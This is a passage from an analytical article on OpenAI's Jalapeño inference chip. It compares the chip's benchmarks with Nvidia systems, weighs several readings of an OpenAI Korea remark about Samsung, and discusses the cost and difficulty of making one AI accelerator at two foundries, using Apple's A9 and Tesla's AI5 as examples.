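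Operators of such systems trade efficiency against speed. A chip that serves many users together produces more tokens for the same electricity, but each user waits longer. A fair test should therefore measure each system along a curve, from many users served slowly to one served quickly. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's curve was better across the tested range. The table gives the two ends of that range, with Jalapeño's figure first in each pair.

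| Model | Nvidia system | Most tokens per second per kilowatt | Shortest time for a whole request | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs. 44,960 | 1.03 vs. 1.80 seconds | 1,459 vs. 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 vs. 11,781 | 1.65 vs. 5.99 seconds | 700 vs. 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 vs. 11,862 | 1.56 vs. 5.31 seconds | 694 vs. 182 |

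Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt when both systems ran at their most efficient, and finished a request 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast when both ran for speed. The work-per-kilowatt figures count what OpenAI calls "mixed" tokens, which appears to mean prompt and answer tokens together. If so, about eight in nine are prompt tokens, which take far fewer resources to process than answer tokens.

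OpenAI also published much larger ratios, up to 104 times, which compare the two systems at the highest speed per user that Nvidia's can reach. On GPT-OSS that speed is 535 tokens per second. To reach it, a GB200 must serve one request at a time, which cuts its output to 427 tokens per second per kilowatt. Jalapeño produces 22,935 at the same speed, about 54 times as many. The ratio is real, but it compares Nvidia's least efficient setting with one that Jalapeño handles comfortably. It shows that OpenAI could offer very fast answers cheaply, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of ordinary traffic.

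The main comparisons leave out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In the version OpenAI described at Hot Chips, seven predictions from the draft model and one pass of the large model can yield up to eight tokens. Jalapeño did not yet use speculative decoding, so OpenAI ran one more comparison on DeepSeek R1 with the method switched on for the GB300 only. Jalapeño's lead shrank, but it still did about 1.5 times as much work per kilowatt and responded 2.2 times as fast. OpenAI expects responses to become another three to five times faster once Jalapeño also uses speculative decoding, but it has not published a measurement.

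OpenAI calculated efficiency by dividing each result by the chip's rated power rather than the power the system drew. Jalapeño stayed at or below 550 watts, so its true efficiency was higher than the published figure, but Nvidia's chips may also have drawn less than their ratings. The chip ratings also leave out the power used by the rest of the system. Shan and colleagues put a full Jalapeño system, with its host rack, at about 160 kilowatts, while its 128 accelerators are rated at only 90 kilowatts in total. Their headline comparison counts all the electricity taken from the utility, and Jalapeño also does better by that measure.

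OpenAI invited SemiAnalysis into its laboratory, where Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs and confirmed the results. They also checked that the models on Jalapeño answered a standard set of math problems about as accurately as on Nvidia chips, so OpenAI had not gained speed by degrading the answers. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers and SemiAnalysis did not run its full suite, so this is stronger evidence than OpenAI's word alone, though it falls short of an independent test. OpenAI also says the advantage is even wider on its own frontier models, but it has published no figures for this.

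Shan and colleagues are enthusiastic about the chip but set out several limits. A single question with an 8,000-token prompt is much easier to tune for than the work of an AI agent, which takes many turns over a long context and puts more strain on the software that stores and retrieves earlier results. SemiAnalysis had seen no Jalapeño results on AgentX, its separate benchmark for agent work, which is a significant gap because OpenAI promotes the chip for agents. The three models were also no longer the newest open ones, and Nvidia and AMD had already published results on larger models such as Kimi K3.

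The choice of system to compare with Jalapeño matters most. Nvidia was already shipping systems based on Rubin, which like Jalapeño uses HBM4, while OpenAI had only engineering samples. TrendForce reported that Bloomberg made the same objection. Shan and colleagues did compare Jalapeño with the Rubin results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. They found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding, and almost the same output per dollar. However, each company supplied figures from its own early hardware rather than from a side-by-side test, so the comparison is useful only as an estimate.

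OpenAI can fairly claim that its first chip, Jalapeño, beat Nvidia's Blackwell on energy efficiency, which is unusual for a first chip. It is not known whether Jalapeño will beat the chips Nvidia is selling by the time OpenAI has Jalapeño in large numbers. The efficiency result matters more to the question of a second foundry, because it gives OpenAI a reason to want as many of its own chips as it can get. If the first chip had been disappointing, talk of a second manufacturer would have been rather implausible.

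### How long development took

Nearly every article about Jalapeño has cited OpenAI's figure of nine months, alongside other figures that seem to contradict it but mostly measure different things.

ServeTheHome, which followed the Hot Chips talk, defines the nine months most clearly, as the time from the first code describing the circuits to tape-out. That leaves out the late-2024 architecture concept and the hiring that Shan and colleagues include in their sixteen months. Tom's Hardware's "less than 18 months" covers defining the chip, designing it with Broadcom and having TSMC make it. That would fit a period from the late-2024 concept to the first chips in early 2026, when, according to its timeline, OpenAI had Codex running. Lorica had also heard nineteen months, but did not say when that count begins.

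OpenAI caused some of the confusion. The summary of its June announcement describes the chip as "developed from design to production in nine months," while the body refers to tape-out. In August, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production. SemiAnalysis also uses "9 months" for the time between tape-out and the published results.

HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* compares the nine months with a usual two to three years from concept to tape-out, but Jalapeño took about a year when counted from its concept. Tom's Hardware considers a year and a half to two years normal for a custom chip designed from scratch. OpenAI was fast by either standard, though by less than the nine-month figure suggests.

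OpenAI attributes much of the speed to its own models. At Hot Chips, its engineers said that AI tools had helped them make major changes up to the day they froze the code, and had made the matrix unit 10 percent smaller than a human design. Tom's Hardware suggests that Broadcom's reuse of circuitry from one customer's chip to the next also helped. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent heavily and made pragmatic choices. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much each factor contributed. Their relative importance matters for future chips because AI tools would presumably help OpenAI design for any foundry, while Broadcom's existing circuitry helps only if Broadcom has it ready for that foundry's node.

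A chip still needs a lot of work after tape-out, even when it gets there very quickly. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists testing the silicon, raising the yield, assembling the systems and maturing the software. OpenAI allowed about thirteen months between Jalapeño's tape-out and first deployment, longer than the design took.

### Deployment and the next generations

OpenAI plans to make its first deployment of Jalapeño by the end of 2026. It expects a limited number of systems that year and greater capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. Shan and colleagues report that production will increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output toward the end of that year. They also report that OpenAI will collect reliability data with its data center partners through January, and that its next goal is 100 megawatts.

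That goal is one percent of the 10 gigawatts in the Broadcom agreement. In June, Tan had spoken of "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026." He probably meant that the first chips would go into sites that will eventually reach that size, not that a gigawatt of Jalapeños would be running by December. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI expected large volumes in 2027. To reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, OpenAI will have to install nearly all of it in the last two or three years, much of it with chips that did not yet exist in September 2026.

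OpenAI intends to keep all the chips. Ho told Axios that the company needs so many that it "can't imagine" when it could sell any. OpenAI will continue to use chips from Nvidia and other suppliers, especially for training, which Jalapeño was not built to do. In June, the company said it was considering its own chips for training too.

Little is public about the second generation, which OpenAI described in August as "deep in development." At Hot Chips, its engineers said the second generation aims for better performance per watt and the third for economical, low-latency serving. According to TrendForce, Bloomberg reported that the second could reach tape-out within months and that work on the third was under way. Ho discusses the roadmap in a section of Lorica's interview headed "HBM4, New Memory," so a later generation may use a different kind of memory, which would be a natural subject for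 research with a memory maker like Samsung.

If the second generation keeps to Jalapeño's pace, a tape-out around the end of 2026 would lead to first deployment in early 2028. Bloomberg's timing also limits what Kim could have meant. Engineers need to know the node before they start the layout. If the second generation was within months of tape-out in late August, OpenAI and Broadcom had therefore almost certainly chosen its foundry before Kim spoke on September 9. That foundry could be Samsung, but the decision would then have been some months old. If TSMC is making the second generation, the third is the earliest whose foundry could still have been undecided.

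When Kim spoke, OpenAI had not publicly named a foundry or process node for its second-generation accelerator. Its August post and ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk don't mention either.

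## What the remark could refer to

OpenAI has no chip factory, so Kim's phrase "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing" cannot be strictly accurate. Samsung might be supplying memory for OpenAI's processors, making Jalapeño alongside TSMC, making a later accelerator, packaging processors, or making a chip for a consumer gadget.

OpenAI would be double-sourcing its accelerators only if Samsung made Jalapeño or a later accelerator while TSMC also kept making them. If Samsung supplied only memory or packaging, TSMC could remain the only maker of the processor dies. A gadget chip would not be a data-center accelerator.

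The word "production" could refer to memory or processors, since factories produce both. OpenAI had already used two of Kim's key terms to describe a memory deal in its October 2025 announcement. It wrote that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to "scale up production of advanced memory chips," and described such chips as essential for "next-generation AI."

Kim began the sentence by listing the chip work among the areas that had "made the most progress and gained the most recognition." The word "progress" suggests that the work was well under way by September, and "recognition" suggests that other people knew about it, which would be odd for a secret foundry contract. But the quote is a translation, and Kim may have meant only that the two companies valued the work.

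### Memory for OpenAI's processors

The most detailed report on Samsung's role concerns HBM4. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a Korea Economic Daily story, based on unnamed industry sources, that Samsung planned to supply OpenAI with up to 800 million gigabits of 12-layer HBM4 in the second half of the year. The memory was for OpenAI's first processor, which the newspaper expected TSMC to start making in the third quarter for a launch by year-end. Samsung declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately reach OpenAI outside business hours.

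Eight gigabits make one gigabyte, so the order would come to as much as 100 million gigabytes, enough for more than 400,000 Jalapeños. "12-layer" means each stack contains twelve DRAM dies. With 24-gigabit dies, a stack holds 36 gigabytes, which matches the capacity per stack that OpenAI disclosed in August. This mildly supports the story, but 36 gigabytes is a standard size for 12-layer HBM4 and doesn't identify the maker. The year-end launch is also consistent with OpenAI's later plans. The quantity is harder to reconcile with them, because OpenAI expects to install only a limited number of systems in 2026. Samsung would have to deliver much of the memory well before OpenAI needed it, or deliver far less than the maximum.

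Memory easily explains the progress and the recognition. OpenAI had working chips with HBM4 by August, and the press had been naming Samsung as the supplier since March. Memory can also explain "research", because Jalapeño runs its memory unusually fast, so the memory maker and the processor's designers have a lot to test together. Memory also fits OpenAI Korea's clarification best, since the letter of intent made Samsung a memory partner.

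The words "chips we are developing" make it harder to read the remark as being about memory. OpenAI develops accelerators and, as far as anyone has reported, no memory, so Kim would have to have meant Samsung's contribution to those accelerators. People do speak that way, and an accelerator is not a finished product without its HBM, but this is not the most natural reading of the sentence. Newspim's separate mention of memory supply also counts slightly against it.

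Memory became more urgent for OpenAI in the autumn. Jie (2026) reported in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* that Samsung had sold all the HBM it could make in 2027, and that SK Hynix's customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. In September, Tom's Hardware had inferred a role for Samsung's foundry, but its later article *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* presented Altman's trip to Korea as an effort to get memory.

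But that was the journalists' framing. Jie writes that the discussions at Samsung were about using AI to make its businesses more competitive. The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026) describes a leadership seminar for about 50 executives, some of them from Samsung's finance and biotechnology units. Companies don't negotiate foundry or memory contracts at such an event, so the visit is poor evidence for either.

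Samsung or OpenAI could confirm the supply by announcing it, or a teardown firm could confirm it by identifying the stacks in a finished Jalapeño. Neither would prove that Kim was referring to memory. To establish that, OpenAI would need to say which Samsung business the remark concerned, which it did not do in its clarification.

### A second manufacturer for Jalapeño

Tom's Hardware suggested that Samsung might become a second source for Jalapeño. This would explain the word "production", because Jalapeño was the only OpenAI accelerator close to mass production in September. "Next-generation" fits less well because Jalapeño is OpenAI's first generation, although Kim might have used the term for any chip not yet used to serve customers.

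The schedule is a bigger problem. Broadcom would have to redo much of the layout for one of Samsung's nodes. If it finished at the end of 2026, and the Samsung version then took about thirteen months from tape-out to first deployment, as the original is taking, the chip would arrive in early 2028, roughly when the second generation is due. OpenAI would have paid for a second layout of a chip it was about to replace. That could still make sense if OpenAI meant to keep buying Jalapeños for years, but no report has described such a plan.

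OpenAI and Broadcom could have started much earlier, in which case a Samsung version might already be close. But SemiAnalysis identified only TSMC nodes in Jalapeño in its August review, and according to Yang, OpenAI said in June that TSMC would manufacture the chip.

The clarification fits poorly with this explanation too. Adding a second manufacturer for a chip that OpenAI had unveiled less than three months earlier would have been a major change to the program, and hardly part of an existing relationship. If Samsung does make Jalapeños, a teardown would eventually show it, because dies from the two foundries would differ in size and transistor structure. A report of a Jalapeño tape-out at Samsung would be an earlier sign.

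### A later accelerator

Based on the wording alone, this would be the best explanation. An OpenAI manager would naturally call the second and third generations of the company's accelerator "the next-generation chips we are developing." In its June announcement, OpenAI wrote of "building a multi-generation platform with partners," which leaves room for new partners.

But OpenAI had not publicly reported a tape-out for either generation by September 9, and a foundry cannot mass-produce a design it has not received. At most, Kim could have been talking about preparations for production, which can be substantial. A foundry gives a prospective customer its layout rules and transistor models, and may make small test chips to let the customer measure how the node performs. Someone could reasonably call this research on production, which is close to Money Today's translation of the remark.

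Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee, visited Altman at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on July 25, according to 钟 (2026), in *三星李在镕飞赴旧金山密会奥特曼*, an article on a Chinese technology site that draws on the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. 钟 wrote that the two were expected to discuss HBM, ordinary DRAM and advanced foundry services. OpenAI did not disclose the topics, so it is a guess that foundry services were on the agenda. By July OpenAI had probably chosen a foundry for the second generation, so any talk of foundry work more likely concerned the third.

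TrendForce, citing The Information and Yonhap, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was exploring Samsung's 2nm node and advanced packaging, but that the talks were at an early stage and had not reached detailed design, testing or manufacturing. This makes similar talks with OpenAI more plausible, because Samsung was evidently discussing this kind of work with AI developers. Reporters were able to learn the node and stage of the Anthropic talks, but the same article gives neither for OpenAI and Samsung.

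The press learned of OpenAI's dealings with Broadcom and TSMC long before OpenAI confirmed them, and Korean newspapers follow Samsung's orders closely. A signed contract for a new accelerator would therefore have had a fair chance of leaking, though exploratory talks could more easily have stayed secret.

The clarification also makes a signed contract unlikely, but it is compatible with an early evaluation of a node. That work might even fall under the letter of intent, which Samsung said was partly for developing technology together. A named node and a tape-out at Samsung, preferably announced by OpenAI or Broadcom, would be convincing confirmation. A very large order might first appear in a filing to the Korean stock exchange, with the customer's name withheld.

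### Advanced packaging

Packaging fits the phrase "joint production" rather well. A new package needs development work on heat, warping and wiring before anyone can produce it in volume, and Samsung could offer OpenAI memory and packaging in one contract.

The letter of intent also gives some support to the idea that Kim meant packaging, because Samsung offered OpenAI its packaging skills when it announced the letter. If that offer led to joint work on packaging, OpenAI Korea could truthfully say that Kim had been referring to the existing relationship.

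There is no further evidence. OpenAI did not mention packaging in its account of the agreements, and Samsung's sentence reads more like advertising than a description of a project. If Samsung packaged dies that TSMC had made, TSMC would have to ship wafers to a competitor, and both companies would share the blame when a finished unit failed. Samsung would more plausibly package a processor made by its own foundry, as its reported talks with Anthropic covered both manufacturing and packaging. In that case, packaging would be part of a deal for a later accelerator.

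A teardown or a report naming Samsung's packaging technology in an OpenAI product would be good evidence. A second packager could help OpenAI if packaging limited its output, but would not add processor dies.

### A chip for a consumer device

A different Samsung project was in the news two days before Kim spoke. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Teams Up with Arm to Develop 2nm On-Device AI Chip* reports that Samsung and Arm, the British company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone, were developing a 2nm chip to run AI models on phones and other devices. It would be a system-on-chip, which combines most of a device's computing functions on one die. Arm was to provide the architecture of its AI accelerator, Samsung's System LSI business would design the whole chip, and Samsung's foundry would make it. Design & Reuse adds that a "Limited Use License" would let Samsung earn money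 from both design and manufacturing.

OpenAI's part in this was only a rumor. Design & Reuse attributes the idea that OpenAI might be the final customer to "market speculation" and notes that none of the three companies had confirmed it. Channel Insider's *Samsung, Arm Team Up on 2nm AI Chip* (2026), published the day before the press conference, also calls the connection speculation. Both reports rely on the financial news site BigGo Finance, so they are not independent. Both also predate Kim's remark, so the remark cannot have prompted the rumor.

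The project would fit the phrase "joint production and research" fairly literally, because Samsung would both design and manufacture the chip. It would also make the statement "Samsung will make a chip for OpenAI" true without taking any work from TSMC.

The Arm chip fits the rest of Kim's sentence badly. Arm and Samsung are reportedly developing it, and OpenAI would at most buy it, whereas Kim spoke of chips that "we" are developing. Arm had approved the initial engineering costs only in late August, about two weeks before Kim spoke, which is too recent for the project to count among the areas of greatest progress. A project that new is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI Korea's explanation that Kim was referring to an existing relationship. The separate rumor about a Samsung chip in OpenAI earbuds might refer to older work, but it is no better supported. A teardown could settle the question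 if OpenAI released a device.

### Ranking the explanations

The percentages below are rough judgments about what Kim mainly had in mind. Another careful reader of the same evidence could easily move ten or fifteen points from one row to another.

| What Kim mainly meant | Estimated chance | Would OpenAI be double-sourcing accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for OpenAI's processors | 65% | No |
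| A later accelerator, probably at an early stage | 20% | Yes, if TSMC also makes accelerators for OpenAI |
| Advanced packaging | 8% | No |
| A chip for a consumer device | 4% | No |
| Jalapeño at a second foundry | 3% | Yes |

Memory comes first because it is the only one of the five possibilities with both a public agreement and a specific press report behind it, and because it fits the clarification without strain. Its lead depends on how much weight the clarification deserves. If OpenAI Korea was mainly trying to contain a slip, a later accelerator belongs much closer to the top, since it fits Kim's words better. But Kim heads a country sales office and was listing things that OpenAI and Samsung do together, so Kim may well have described a memory partnership in terms that a chip engineer would have avoided.

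The order of the last three is less certain than the gap between them and the top two. Packaging ranks above the consumer chip because Samsung had publicly offered packaging to OpenAI, and making Jalapeño at a second foundry ranks last because of its schedule.

These estimates are only about what Kim's sentence referred to, not the chance that Samsung will someday make an OpenAI accelerator. Kim could have been talking about memory while engineers elsewhere in the two companies were evaluating Samsung's 2nm node.

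## What it takes to use two foundries

If OpenAI wanted processors from both TSMC and Samsung, it could have both make the same chip, have each make a different generation, or have each make different parts of one product. These arrangements differ greatly in cost and in the risks they protect against, though people call all of them double-sourcing.

### Three ways to divide the work

Having both foundries make the same chip offers the most protection. If one has yield or capacity problems, the other is already making a near-identical product and may be able to take over some of the orders. Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made* adds that the customer gains leverage over price and wafer supply. But the customer pays for the physical design twice and has to test and support two versions for as long as they are in use. Moving orders also takes time, because the second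 foundry needs spare capacity and a new wafer takes months to make.

A company can instead use one foundry for its current chip and another for the next. The Korean startup FuriosaAI used Samsung's 14nm process for its first accelerator and TSMC's 5nm process for its second, according to TrendForce's *South Korean AI IC Design Companies Shifting to Dual-Foundry Model* (2024). Each new generation needs a new layout and new masks at any foundry, so the extra expense comes mostly from learning the second foundry's tools and licensing circuits for its process. The customer gains some bargaining power, and a failure at one foundry would not ruin both generations. But the customer would have no quick replacement for a delayed chip. If TSMC fell behind on Jalapeño, OpenAI could not make up the shortfall with a half-finished successor at Samsung.

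A company that splits its chips between foundries by generation also uses two foundries only while both generations are in production. Once it stops ordering the older chip, it has changed foundries. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's foundry customers reportedly flock to TSMC* described three companies' choice of TSMC for their later products as an exodus from Samsung, while TrendForce called much the same trend a dual-foundry model.

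Jalapeño probably already divides the work by part, with dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung. OpenAI could go further and have Samsung make one of the logic dies, most obviously the input/output die, which is already separate. Dies from the two foundries would still need matching connections. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for products built from several dies, includes the cost of designing that interface at each node, as well as the cost of designing the package. Dividing a product by part can free capacity at a crowded foundry, but it makes the customer more dependent on its suppliers, because a shortage of either part holds up the finished unit.

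### Why Samsung cannot use TSMC's layout

A foundry provides its layout rules and transistor models in a process design kit, a confidential package of files for design software. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), there are thousands of rules, including how wide a wire must be and how far it must be from the next one. A layout that follows TSMC's rules would break Samsung's throughout the chip.

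Engineers would have to replace the standard cells as well as change the wires. Standard cells are small, ready-made circuits that perform a simple logical operation or store a bit, and engineers build most of a processor from them. The cells in a library have fixed heights so that software can line them up in rows. A library for an advanced node such as TSMC's N2 contains tens of thousands of cells, with several versions of each for different speeds and power levels. Samsung's cells have different dimensions and delays, so the rows, wiring and signal timing all have to change. According to Wong and colleagues, moving to a new cell library causes more rework than any other step in a port.

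Large chips also contain circuits that the designer has licensed, such as memory controllers and network connections. Wong and colleagues write that only 20 to 30 percent of the code in most systems-on-chip is custom. Licensed circuits are often designed for a particular process. Synopsys, one of the main suppliers, sells them for Samsung processes from 65nm to SF2, the basic version of Samsung's 2nm node, so OpenAI could probably buy many of the common ones. Broadcom's fast connections are a harder problem, because customers get to use them when Broadcom handles the rest of the chip design. If Broadcom did not have them ready on Samsung's node, OpenAI would have to replace them.

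The two foundries' transistors also differ. TSMC's 3nm node uses FinFETs, in which current flows through a thin upright fin and the gate, which switches the current on and off, covers the fin on three sides. Samsung has used gate-all-around transistors in its most advanced nodes since 2022. These replace the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets, and the gate wraps around each one. To make them, Samsung must etch away temporary layers between the sheets without damaging the silicon on either side, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk says Samsung's Texas fab outclasses TSMC's US-based fabs*. The same circuit made with the two kinds of transistor will differ in speed, power and heat. TSMC's 2nm node also uses gate-all-around transistors, so OpenAI will have to make this change eventually even if it stays with TSMC.

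### Porting a chip step by step

Moving a design to another process, which engineers call porting, is "not a small job," according to Lu Dai, a Qualcomm vice president interviewed in *Qualcomm's Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide* (Smith, 2026). Dai says a project leader has to ask management for a separate one-time engineering budget, and that companies that give the work to a cheaper team abroad often save less time and labor than they hoped.

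OpenAI could keep the architecture and most of the code that describes Jalapeño's circuits, but Broadcom, or another design partner, would have to start the physical design again. Software would translate the code into a network of cells from Samsung's library. Engineers would decide where the large blocks go, lay out the power supply, place the cells, connect them, and build the network that carries the clock signal across the chip. They would repeat much of this until every signal arrived on time, even with slow transistors, low voltage or high temperatures.

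Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, need separate treatment because standard cells don't cover them. Synopsys' *Showcasing AI-Driven Analog Design Migration at Samsung SAFE Forum* describes a tool that matches the devices and layers in one design kit to those in another and automatically adjusts the result. The example moves a small circuit from Samsung's 14nm process to its 5nm process, so even a customer that stays with one foundry has to do this work when it changes nodes.

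Verification, or proving that a design does what it should, accounts for up to 70 percent of the effort in a chip project, according to Wong and colleagues. A port avoids much of this work because the engineers have already tested the code. They still have to prove that the new network of cells behaves exactly as the code specifies, and check the new layout's timing, power use and compliance with Samsung's rules.

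Before tape-out, Samsung would probably make the usual small test chips, which for Jalapeño should include the memory interface. After tape-out, the foundry makes the masks. An advanced chip needs more than 60 printed layers, each with its own mask, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, and a full set costs tens of millions of dollars. The wafers then take three to four months to make. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and Jalapeño needed a corrected version at TSMC, so the budget has to allow for the extra masks and months of at least one correction.

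Once it had working dies from Samsung, OpenAI would still have to package them with memory to make accelerators. The Samsung die would probably differ from TSMC's in size and contact positions, so the base layer that connects it to the memory would also need a new design. OpenAI would have to show that six HBM4 stacks run reliably at full speed through Samsung's version of the interface, and that the package withstands the heat. It would also have to choose between having TSMC package a competitor's dies and qualifying Samsung's packaging and transistors at the same time.

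The last job is software. The same programs should run on both versions if the number of cores and the instructions are the same, but they may run at different speeds. If Samsung's version had a different clock speed, OpenAI would have to retune some kernels or accept slower results on one version. When chips share a large model, the slowest can also hold up the rest, so OpenAI would probably fill each rack with only one version, which would slightly complicate repairs and spare parts.

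### Apple's A9

The best-measured example of one processor made by two foundries is Apple's A9, the main chip of the iPhone 6s in 2015. Samsung made it on a 14nm process and TSMC on a 16nm process, and the two dies differed in size. Tom's Hardware's *iPhone 6s* attributed the decision to use both foundries to supply. Apple earned up to 70 percent of its revenue from iPhones, FinFETs were new to both foundries, and neither was likely to have enough capacity or a high enough yield to fill the whole order.

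Some owners began comparing the two versions when they learned of them. Apple responded with a rare public statement that battery life varied by only 2 to 3 percent between phones (Smith and Ho, 2015, *Analyzing Apple's Statement on TSMC and Samsung A9 SoCs*). In Tom's Hardware's tests, the two chips were within about 2 percent of each other on nearly every measure of speed. Battery tests were less consistent. Ars Technica ran its own battery tests, which PhoneArena's *Most benchmark tests support Apple's claim* and AppleInsider's *Tests confirm marginal difference between Samsung, TSMC-made A9 chips* (2015) summarized.

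| Battery test | Tester | Version that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Basemark OS II | Tom's Hardware | Samsung, by 10.8% |
| GFXBench | Tom's Hardware | Samsung, by 3.5% |
| GFXBench | Ars Technica, via PhoneArena | TSMC, by 4.3% |
| Browsing over Wi-Fi | Ars Technica, via PhoneArena | TSMC, by 2.2% |
| WebGL | Ars Technica, via PhoneArena | Samsung, by 1% |
| Geekbench 3 | Ars Technica, via AppleInsider | TSMC, by 28% |

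The two GFXBench results point in opposite directions. Each tester had one phone of each kind, and even chips from a single wafer vary in the voltage they need, so most of these gaps could easily come from the individual phones rather than the foundries. Tom's Hardware suspected something was wrong with the Geekbench test. Consumer Reports later found "no appreciable difference" in two tests of its own, according to Ars Technica's *Consumer Reports* (2015).

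So Apple's engineers managed to make two versions that customers could treat as the same product. But Apple used only TSMC for its next phone chip, the A10. Smith and Ho say companies rarely double-source such processors partly because a second foundry makes it harder to limit the variation between chips.

The A9 is only a moderately good guide to what OpenAI could expect. Both versions of the A9 used FinFETs, while a Samsung Jalapeño would have gate-all-around transistors. A phone processor is also idle most of the time, which hides differences in efficiency. Accelerators in a data center run under heavy load all day, and OpenAI's supply of electricity is limited. If one version needed 5 percent more power for the same work, a one-gigawatt site filled with it would lose the equivalent of nearly 50 megawatts of computing.

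### Tesla's AI5 and AI6

Tesla's plan is closer to what OpenAI would face. TSMC and Samsung are both to make its AI5 processor (now called SI5), an inference chip for cars, robots and data centers. On an earnings call in October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "it makes sense to have both Samsung and TSMC focused on AI5." He wanted a surplus and said Tesla could use any chips left over from cars and robots in its data centers. Tom's Hardware suggested that Tesla might also have wanted to work out the problems at Samsung's new Texas plant before giving it the chip after AI5, but Musk denied this.

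Musk wrote in November 2025 that the versions would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently." Tesla wanted its software to work identically on both.

The TSMC version of Tesla's chip reportedly uses 3nm FinFETs and the Samsung version 2nm gate-all-around transistors, according to Jin (2026), in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*. Tom's Hardware had expected Tesla to choose more similar nodes, probably TSMC's 5nm class and Samsung's 4nm class. It argued that pairing a 5nm-class chip with one on Samsung's 2nm node made little sense because their power, heat and performance would differ. A Taiwanese design company, Global Unichip, is said to be helping with the TSMC version. Nam (2026) writes in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* that Samsung fitted the design to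 its own process. Tesla thus seems to have two teams of partners working on the physical design in parallel. This costs more but saves a lot of time, and Jin puts the Samsung version only about a quarter behind.

Tesla's AI5 is easier to make at two foundries than Jalapeño would be. Its die is roughly 430 square millimeters, about half the largest printable size, compared with 840 for Jalapeño. It also has no HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (2026) identified twelve ordinary memory packages from SK Hynix on the module Musk showed in April. Tesla can therefore avoid requalifying HBM and its fine-wired base layer, which might be one of the hardest parts of using a second foundry for OpenAI.

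Musk congratulated the team on AI5's tape-out in April 2026 and thanked both foundries, but later reports suggest that only TSMC's version was finished then. In July, a Samsung engineer revealed on LinkedIn that Samsung's version had taped out, then deleted the post after the press noticed it. On July 22, Musk said that high-volume production should begin around the middle of 2027 (황, 2026, *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*). In September, the Texas plant was reportedly starting work ahead of schedule (Farooqui, 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*).

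Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's next-generation chips at its Texas plant. Reports connect the contract above all with AI6, now called SI6, which Samsung has agreed to make until 2033. Tesla's plan for AI6 has changed at least once. In November 2025 Musk said both foundries would make it, about a year after AI5. Mujtaba's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* reports that Musk later assigned AI6 to Samsung in Texas and an improved chip, AI6.5, to TSMC in Arizona. 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026) describes slides from November 2026 that still show AI5 at both foundries but AI6 only on Samsung's 2nm node. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) gives 2029 to 2030 as the expected date.

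Tesla has therefore moved from having two foundries make the same chip toward giving each a different generation. It will still pay for two designs, but with AI6.5 the second should give it a better chip. Tesla has shown with AI5 that a company will pay to port an AI chip from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors. It won't be clear how the two versions compare in performance, or what their yields are, until Tesla has both in volume.

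### The cost of a port per chip

Chip companies rarely publish what a port costs, so any estimate has to start from the cost of a whole design. International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm, estimates that a fairly large 2nm chip costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). A port repeats little of the software work and only some of the verification. Subtracting the full cost of both leaves $257 million.

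That remainder includes some architecture work that a port would not repeat, but it leaves out the verification that a port needs. The example below therefore assumes $250 million, a round number for illustration and not a quote from any foundry. The real figure could be much lower, because IBS assumes a company that starts with no circuits of its own and doesn't use AI design tools, whereas OpenAI has a finished chip and uses such tools heavily. IBS's figures also vary between reports. Its estimate for a 5nm design is $416 million in ETNews' *Increase in costs forsmaller micro-processes* and about $540 million in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry Hopes to Gain Clients As Chip Designers Ease Geopolitical Risks*.

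*Mozart* (2025), a paper on the design of specialized chips, gives the standard formula for spreading a one-time cost over a production run:

cost per chip = recurring cost + one-time cost / number of chips

The one-time cost of a port is spread over only the chips the second foundry makes, since the first foundry's chips would be made without the port. The table shows this cost per chip for the assumed $250 million and for a lower and a higher figure.

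| Assumed cost of the port | Per chip, for 50,000 chips | Per chip, for 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2,000 | $100 |
| **$250 million** | **$5,000** | **$250** |
| $500 million | $10,000 | $500 |

Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* reports another IBS estimate, of $30,000 for a 2nm wafer. With the 26 defect-free dies per wafer from the earlier yield example, each die would cost about $1,150, before memory and packaging. The port would cost more than four times as much as the silicon for 50,000 chips, and about a fifth as much as the silicon for a million. If each group of 128 chips needs about 160 kilowatts, as Jalapeño systems do, 50,000 chips would use about 63 megawatts and a million about 1.25 gigawatts.

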